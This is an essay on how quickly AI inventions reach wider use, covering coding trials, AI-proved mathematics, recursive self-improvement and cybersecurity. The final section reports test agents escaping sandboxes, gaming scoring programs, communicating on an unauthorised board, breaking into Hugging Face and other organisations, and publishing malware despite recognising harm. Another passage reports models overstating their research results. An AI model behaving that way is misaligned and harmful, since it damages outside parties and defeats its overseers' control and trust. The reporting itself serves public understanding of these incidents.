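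By the 1980s Everett Rogers, who studied diffusion, was writing about a related idea he called "re-invention", the degree to which users change an innovation while adopting it. Earlier diffusion researchers had assumed that adopters copied an innovation exactly. Rogers thought that innovations people could alter spread faster and lasted longer. Claude Code is an example of re-invention, because some early users gave it jobs unrelated to programming. Anthropic cited these uses when it launched Claude Cowork in January 2026.

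James Fleck, who studied industrial robots in British factories, coined "innofusion" in 1988 for innovation that happens during diffusion. Suppliers and customers only discovered what a robot needed to do while struggling to make it work on a particular factory floor. If Fleck was right, nobody could have finished the product before it began to spread.

Economists have concentrated on the cost of co-invention. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in 1995 that a better general-purpose technology makes it more worthwhile to invent uses for it, and that new uses make it more worthwhile to improve the technology. Neither side is paid for all the benefit its work brings the other, so both may invest too little. A year later, Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied large organisations that were replacing mainframes with networks of smaller computers. Those with the most elaborate systems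 often had much to gain but moved late, because co-invention cost them the most.

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) draw on this work to explain why adopting a technology is not the same as using it well. Among firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text it generated grew about fourfold by March 2026. This is consistent with firms continuing to find uses after they sign up, although longer answers would also raise the total.

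A trick for getting better work out of a model can spread as a few lines of text, so only one user has to discover it. But each company has to work out its own reorganisation, because its staff and old systems differ from those of other companies. User innovation in software can therefore be very quick while much of the co-invention remains slow.

### How users' tricks became products

The best-known prompting trick began with players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3. In 2020 they found that the model could solve arithmetic problems it usually got wrong if a character explained the working step by step, and they posted examples on the forum 4chan. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described similar techniques in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* in February 2021. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published systematic tests of the technique, which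 they called "chain-of-thought prompting". That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to build the idea into the reasoning models it released in September 2024, so users no longer had to ask for it. The players did not invent that training method, and researchers were exploring similar ideas by 2021, so reasoning models might well have arrived without the players' discovery. But people outside the laboratories had found an ability in GPT-3 that later became the basis of a new method, so in this case use contributed to invention as well as product design.

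Instruction files are a more ordinary example. An agent starts a new session without knowing a project's conventions, such as which tests to run or which folders to leave alone. By 2024 Cursor, a company building on other firms' models, let developers write these conventions in a file that its editor read, and developers were publishing collections of such files for others to copy. Claude Code, released in February 2025, looks for a file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, told Y Combinator in 2026 that the idea came from seeing users write notes for the model to read. By May 2025 OpenAI's Codex read a similar file, AGENTS.md. Several companies' agents supported that format by August, and in December OpenAI handed it to a foundation run by the Linux Foundation.

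The practice has since grown into "skills", which are reusable instructions for a complicated job. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use them. Writing such files also seems to be associated with better code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares public projects before and after they started using agents. Quality fell in projects with little written guidance and showed little sign of recovering, whereas projects with more guidance had an initial drop that later shrank. Careful teams may simply write both better instructions and better code. The projects with the most elaborate setups, which coordinated agents, also ended up with 31% more duplicated code.

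Agents tend to stop before a long job is finished. In July 2025 a developer named Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line script that gives an agent the same instructions over and over, each time with a fresh start, so that it picks up whatever remains undone. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent character in *The Simpsons*. By the end of the year Anthropic was offering an official Ralph Wiggum plug-in for Claude Code. When the agent tries to stop, the plug-in makes it continue working.

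A factory owner who found a better way to arrange motors could keep it to himself, so rivals had to visit his factory or hire his engineers to learn it. Huntley put his method on a blog, and anyone with an agent could use it right away. This is a reason to expect the early-adoption stage to be much shorter for software than it was for electricity.

### What the productivity trials measured

Early experiments tested code completion. *The effects of generative AI on high skilled work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines three trials from 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group of the 4,867 developers in the trials. Those developers completed about 26% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. It is still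 good evidence that code completion helped ordinary company programmers, but not much evidence about agents.

A count of pull requests can also mislead, because a developer with AI might split the same work into more of them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. In this study from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sixteen developers listed 246 real jobs on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each job. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

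The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact the jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They knew their code extremely well, their projects averaged over a million lines, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. The researchers warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times remains more useful than the slowdown figure, because it gives a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

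METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for money, and METR (2026) concluded that the data had become unreliable.

| Study | Tools | Developers | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion, 2022–23 | 4,867 | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Early-2025 tools, mainly Cursor | 16 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
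| METR, returning developers | Late-2025 agents | 10 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new developers | Late-2025 agents | 47 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three, so it saves 26% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

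METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 made this worse. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one job while working on something else and could not say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. With assumptions chosen to favour AI, the estimated overall speedup rises from 6% to about 20%.

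The earlier trial had some of the same problems. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. As an average over all the developers' work, the 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic even for early 2025.

METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but then the developers most enthusiastic about AI would be even less likely to sign up. Wide adoption has made the standard evidence for the product stage hard to collect, because few good programmers will agree to be in the control group.

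Surveys are a poor substitute. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools improved greatly. Perhaps developers became more realistic, or perhaps they now compare the latest agent with last year's instead of with working by hand.

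### Where the extra code goes

Faster coding matters to the rest of the economy only if it leads to more or better software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output increased among developers who had adopted completion and both kinds of agent. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version.

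| Output | Increase after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17-fold |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Some developers may choose to adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate all these figures. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including tests with coding tools that did not use AI. The steady decline down the table is harder to explain by this timing.

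Their explanation is that code and human effort are complements. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release, and extra code is little use without that work. If the amount of code rises by a factor A, and people do no more work at the next step, output there rises by a factor of:

(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how heavily the next step depends on code rather than on human effort, and σ is how easily each can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, so ρ is about −3. The values of θ below are only illustrative.

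| Increase in code | Output of next step, θ = 0.5 | Output of next step, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.68 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 2.15 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 2.15 times |

Once code output has grown tenfold, further increases hardly help. Narayanan makes the same point more simply in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He divides software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and thinks coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. If that third became instant and nothing else changed, developers would work 1.5 times as fast.

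The formula holds human effort fixed at the later steps, but companies can move people to those steps. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises their results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, and approving one took 56.1% longer. Labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Firms completed 13.7% more tasks, a result of borderline statistical significance. Earlier AI assistants had barely raised the number of completed tasks.

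Hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems, because engineers who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new reviewers would need time to learn it. About 79% of the firms had bought AI tools for code review, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) describes a similar pile-up in data from more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs in August 2026. Since the first quarter, activity on unfinished branches of code had grown by 40%, yet most teams were not delivering any faster.

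Consumers have seen even less of the increase. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and among Chrome extensions. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied, and a growing share of apps had almost no users. This may reflect people's limited time for apps as much as poor quality.

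App stores also don't carry software that companies write for their own use, including the programs Narayanan expects to be written for a single team or person. If companies had already begun to write such programs, this study would probably have missed them.

### Defects and review

The software does not seem to have become much worse by the available measures. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer. But the firms studied pay for detailed data on their engineers and, as Woodruff notes, may be better run than most. Bug reports are also a poor guide to serious outages.

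Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests by agents with similar ones by people in public projects up to July 2025. Developers later undid 6.1% of the changes written by Codex, about half the rate for people. Agents' code was also less likely to contain warning signs of security problems, such as passwords written into the program. But developers may give agents the easier jobs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research in which agents did best on simple, low-risk changes such as documentation, and another study that links their use to more complex code. Complexity may not cause a bug for years, so reversals and bug reports would not reveal it yet.

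Stability is a more immediate concern. *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025), from Google's DORA research programme, found that teams using more AI delivered more software but had less stable releases. Confident Commit reports that by August 2026 the success rate for builds of teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, so teams may be learning to handle the extra code.

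Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding has, output rises by 341.4%. Better models could speed up review by writing code that needs less checking or by checking code reliably themselves. In that case, a delay that now looks like slow adaptation would turn out to depend partly on invention. Woodruff worries that managers will speed up approvals by letting one model approve another's work. Approval times would fall whether or not the checking was reliable, and a company might not find out for months whether anyone still understood its code.

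## AI research and mathematics: when developers use their own models

An AI laboratory can put a new model to work within days of finishing it. The users are its own researchers, so nobody has to launch a product, find customers or wait for a regulator. In AI research, they are also building the next model, so their use of the current one contributes directly to invention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to hold back AI's effects, but those stages take almost no time inside a laboratory, which makes this the hardest case for their scheme.

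Mathematics shows most clearly how short the path from invention to use can be, because laboratories publish their models' proofs and computers can often check them.

### From an unreleased model to a proof

Several of the best-known proofs of 2026 came from models that the public could not use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports the earliest proof in the table below, and djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports the latest.

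| Date in 2026 | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to Paul Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture of 1946 | Internal OpenAI model |
| 8 September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Internal Anthropic models |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, asks whether a smooth flow that follows these equations can "blow up", or develop infinite speeds. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work,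 or about a century for one agent running nonstop.

The 88 hours exclude the earlier work that the proof built on, and the origin of that work is disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

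By October, such results no longer needed thousands of agents. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it made progress on about one in eleven. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success, including failed attempts, was about $1,100 to $11,000. The model solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%.

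An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had produced an even cheaper batch of solutions. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* gives the company's estimate that generating the text to solve all ten problems would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers.

The most striking result of October concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had only excluded zeros from a narrowing sliver at the edges, but OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens says he had thought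 such a result was "complete science fiction". Six weeks later Alpöge used internal versions of Claude to prove the hypothesis itself.

To measure the overall pace, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, some by AI and some by people with heavy AI help. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, although some people had suspected that AI was best at finding counterexamples.

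Narayanan and Kapoor separate developing AI from deploying it, but in these cases the model's developers were also its first users, and their results were of immediate interest to people elsewhere. The Navier–Stokes proof came before a product launch, so a forecaster who expected no effects until launch would have missed it.

### Proofs arrive faster than understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that mathematics suffers when companies treat its famous problems as a benchmark.

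*Even more on AI and math* gives a researcher's first-hand account of trying to understand an AI-generated proof. He had once failed to solve the problem himself and had since given it to other people without success. Although the proof was in his own research area, he struggled to see the intuition behind it or to keep all its notation in his head. He and a colleague asked AI to look for faults, and it found none. He believed the proof was correct, yet decided the easiest way forward was to prove the result himself.

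AI may also weaken the incentive to explain a result. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem as an informal remark on the last slide of a talk, after he had left academia and founded a start-up. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it into a proper theory. He now thinks that by claiming the result he removed the reason for anyone else to write it up, since mathematicians give the credit to whoever is first. A company that publishes hundreds of proofs a day could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

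The October release contained 722 papers, including a 199-page paper on the zeta function. If an expert needed a month to understand each paper, the whole set would take 60 years of work. Thousands of mathematicians could divide that work fairly quickly, but only a few specialists may be able to follow any one paper. Computers could check about 42% of the results sooner, because those came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The others needed human readers. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

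Mathematicians don't always need to understand a proof to use the theorem. Many papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those results became unconditional when Alpöge proved it. Other researchers built on the October result within days, according to Leech and colleagues, and four other papers in the same release cited it. The Fields medallists' objection is therefore strongest where mathematicians want new ideas from a proof, and weaker where they only need to know that a statement is true.

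Mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. The figure gives little indication of how large those contributions were, because it includes papers where AI found the main argument and papers where it only checked a calculation. Some authors may also have used AI without disclosing it.

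Practical effects outside mathematics are harder to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results and doesn't expect anybody to deploy the slightly faster Fourier transform soon. The result on the zeta function guarantees that some methods of testing for prime numbers always work, but engineers already had fast methods that almost never fail. Aaronson is sure that practical value would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well.

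In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan predicts new tools and jobs for helping people understand AI's solutions. In his scheme this would be a form of adaptation, which mathematicians have had only months to begin. AI found the proofs in hours or days, but how quickly people absorb them depends partly on how many experts there are and what the profession rewards.

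### How much AI research can AI do?

A mathematical proof does not change the model that found it, but if a model can do AI research, developers can use its results to build the next model, which may do the research better. Three studies from 2026 tested parts of this work.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, July | Answer two unpublished research questions | Agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results |
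| Epoch AI, October | Invent a training method as good as a recent human one | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, October | Choose experiments and draw conclusions in eight research tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts |

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions that researchers had already worked on but had not published. The advantage of this kind of test, Narayanan explains in *What will be left for us to work on?*, is that the judges have thought about the problem for months and an agent can't look up their answer. Two questions are a very small sample, though, and researchers may be too critical of an agent that approaches their own problem differently. Even so, the agents did not fail because of the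 engineering, which they completed without help.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a more demanding test that required models to come up with a new idea. Their experiments cost thousands of dollars, but the results still fell far short of the human method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method. Tests like this go out of date quickly, since each new model may have been exposed to the answer. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so a laboratory that relied on such reports would need people to check them. Software firms have a similar problem because agents write code faster than engineers can review it.

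*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether a model can choose good experiments. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The researchers compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best model of December 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, and ten months later Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as those attempts.

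People often say that AI research is limited more by computing power than by ideas. If so, a model that learns as much from fewer experiments eases the main constraint. On tasks like those in *TasteVal*, a laboratory using Opus 5.5 would in effect have more than twice as many chips.

These results are fairly consistent, because a model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment for a set task and still be poor at inventing a method or deciding which question is worth asking. Narayanan makes a similar distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks whose results are not. He thinks AI could soon make AI systems much faster and more efficient, because a laboratory can measure both. He is more doubtful about creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

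Later results have weakened one of his doubts. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which people connect apparently unrelated fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. Three months later Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces one geometric object with another from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said that the two problems could not be further apart. The solutions show that a model can make a surprising connection after enough practice with problems it can verify, but AI may not be as creative in fields where answers are harder to check than in mathematics.

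### The argument from recursive self-improvement

The best-known opponents of Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. One of them, the writer and doctor Scott Alexander, replied to the essay on the group's behalf in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Alexander argues that slow adoption hardly matters inside an AI laboratory, because few regulations apply there and the staff are unusually good at using AI and already work with the latest models. He says these models speed up research, which produces better models, which speed up research further. In 2025, he and his co-authors expected this loop to begin within two to ten years. They think it will end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They also think the laboratories can then use superintelligence to overcome the remaining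 obstacles elsewhere, for example by having it influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Simple arithmetic shows why the loop could be so powerful. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop a new model, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next model takes 8 months, the one after that a little over 5, and so on. The total time for any number of models is less than:

12 / (1 − 1/1.5) = 36 months

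On these assumptions, an unlimited number of generations would fit into three years. This can't happen, because training a model and running experiments take time however clever the researchers are. Suppose instead that 3 of the original 12 months never get shorter.

| Generation | Months needed if all the work speeds up | Months needed if 3 months stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
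| 3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Total for ten generations | 35 | 57 |

The fixed part prevents an explosion, since a generation can never take less than three months. But ten generations still take less than five years instead of ten. An unavoidable delay in each round is therefore a good argument against infinite speed, but a much weaker one against very fast progress. The speedup also depends on the factor of 1.5 lasting. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the factor could fall to 1, and generations would stop getting shorter.

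Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take a gradually larger role in its own development, without a sudden moment when self-improvement is achieved. Alexander agrees that there need not be a sudden moment, but he expects growth to be steep as well as continuous, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest.

*AI 2027* expects politicians, government staff and the armed forces, as well as the laboratories, to adopt AI early, and argues that the boldest users set the pace. In 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and had to be taken down briefly. It soon returned, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Alexander uses this as evidence against the idea that fear of errors will delay AI for decades.

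He also cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The American Medical Association's figure for second opinions on a diagnosis is only 12%. The difference probably comes from the questions and the people surveyed, so neither figure establishes how far AI has changed medicine. But Alexander is right that doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to buy anything.

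### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improvement in their original essay, which surprised Alexander. They explain why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, even if it happens, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them.

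Narayanan develops this reply in *What will be left for us to work on?*, which separates four achievements that people tend to treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them implies any of the others. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which sailors can call by one name from a distance but need to tell apart as they get closer.

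Self-improvement is a vague term. At one extreme, a language model might suggest many small changes to a training process and keep the ones that work. Narayanan regards this as little more than an automated search over settings, which researchers have had for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. A company could announce self-improvement after achieving something close to the modest version, so the announcement alone would be little evidence of what happens next.

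His main example of an outside limit is medicine. Developing a treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. If a superintelligent system designed a perfect cancer drug tomorrow, it would save the years researchers now lose on drugs that fail, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see whether they lived longer. The Swedish mammography trial involved the same kind of wait.

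Other limits come from nature or from institutions. Chaos prevents precise weather forecasts a year ahead, and Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, which people have nearly reached already. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because modernising it requires many parties to act together.

Narayanan also thinks existing models could transform the economy if people spent a couple of decades making them reliable, connecting them to other systems and changing the rules. A better model released next week would do none of that work. He concludes that nothing an AI company does in its laboratory will put everyone out of work at once.

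This reply works well against the claim that a more capable model transforms the economy simply by existing, but less well against Alexander's actual argument. He expects people and AI systems to use the new capability to work on the obstacles. Making software reliable and connecting it to old systems are at least partly technical jobs, and a much better model might do them in months.

### Recursive technology and recursive adoption

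Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an investment firm's analysis, sums up Narayanan and Kapoor's position as "Recursive Technology ≠ Recursive Adoption". AI may improve itself at an accelerating rate, but its adoption should follow the same S-shaped curve as earlier technologies, levelling off when the remaining potential users have less to gain. The firm also notes that the share of American adults using AI daily for work had been fairly stable. The data are from early 2026 or before, so they reflect the use of weaker models than today's.

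*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) accepts most of this but raises a good objection. The economy can change even if slow firms don't, because new firms that use AI well can take their customers. A few highly productive firms might then serve a large part of the market while most workers still make little use of AI.

How fast this happens depends on how much faster the new firms grow. If their sales grow at a steady rate relative to everyone else's, their market share follows the same logistic curve that describes the spread of factory motors.

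| Growth of new firms relative to the rest | Years to reach half the market |
|---|---|
| 15% a year | 33 |
| 35% a year | 15 |
| 65% a year | 9 |

Even if new firms grew 15% a year faster than established ones, which would be a great success for most companies, they would take 33 years to reach half the market, as long as electric motors took. Software start-ups can grow much faster, but a new hospital or law firm still has to find staff, obtain licences and win trust. New firms can therefore get around slow organisations by displacing them, though this will probably happen fastest in industries that already have few outside limits.

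### What each side has to assume

How fast invention happens and how fast it affects the wider world are separate questions. Mathematics produced results extremely quickly in 2026, but they have had hardly any practical effects so far. Even if AI research became equally fast, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy.

Alexander's conclusion assumes both that AI research will be fast and that a sufficiently capable system can remove or avoid most of the outside limits. The second assumption is plausible for outdated regulations, badly organised companies and the cost of adapting software. It is less plausible for the time a disease takes to develop, or for decisions that people want humans to make no matter what is lost as a result.

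Narayanan and Kapoor must assume the opposite, that enough of the limits will hold even when a very capable system is working to remove them. They support this partly by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But a system trying to shorten an approval process might not need that kind of persuasion. It could make a good case that the process was wasteful, and the officials might be right to agree.

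Their premise is also partly a recommendation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. A limit that people choose to keep can disappear if they change their minds, for instance because a rival country or company has dropped it. Narayanan agrees that keeping such limits will take hard political work.

This helps to explain why they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The admission makes sense only if they think a capable enough system might remove some of the outside limits, since otherwise self-improvement would give them no reason to doubt their forecast. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

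An announcement that a laboratory has automated its own research would therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Alexander's view would have much stronger support if AI then removed an obstacle unrelated to the laboratory, for example if it found a way to shorten drug trials and regulators accepted it.

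## Cybersecurity: effects without wide adoption

A laboratory's use of its own models can also harm people who have never used them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had not planned to release the model mainly responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when a company deploys AI, not when it develops it, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that efforts to limit harm should focus more on deployment. That conclusion is hard to defend in cybersecurity, where a model can harm outsiders without being released.

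### Break-ins during testing

AI companies test how well a new model can attack computers to learn what safeguards it will need. They usually weaken or remove the safeguards for the test and run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no route to outside systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its agents escaped while looking for answers to test questions they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

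METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Nobody had told them to attack another company. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) adds that some agents recognised that their actions were unethical and went ahead anyway.

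In May, during training, OpenAI's agents first found unauthorised ways to communicate and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected.

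Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded in September that the models had also behaved badly. They explained away evidence that their targets were real and kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents. When it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

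Meta and Google have disclosed similar break-ins during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a laboratory has in effect deployed an agent once the agent can reach real systems. The claim would then hold, but "deployment" would no longer mean making a capability available to users, and a regulator who waited for a product launch would act too late.

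They also think people can keep AI under control without scientific breakthroughs, and that this does not look especially hard. Anthropic's incidents partly support this view, since proper isolation would probably have prevented all four. OpenAI's experience is less reassuring, because its agents found new ways out after engineers closed the earlier ones.

In one respect the models were more dangerous before release than afterwards. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the models under test had no such filters.

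### One attacker, many defenders

Most criminals have to wait until somebody releases a capable model, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Torreggiani and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which an open-source AI tool for testing security exposed data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions.

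Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that on one benchmark, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 97,664 security flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, whose own count had passed 100,000 a day earlier, attributes most of the increase to AI.

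Fixes have come much more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count, last updated on 2 November.

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
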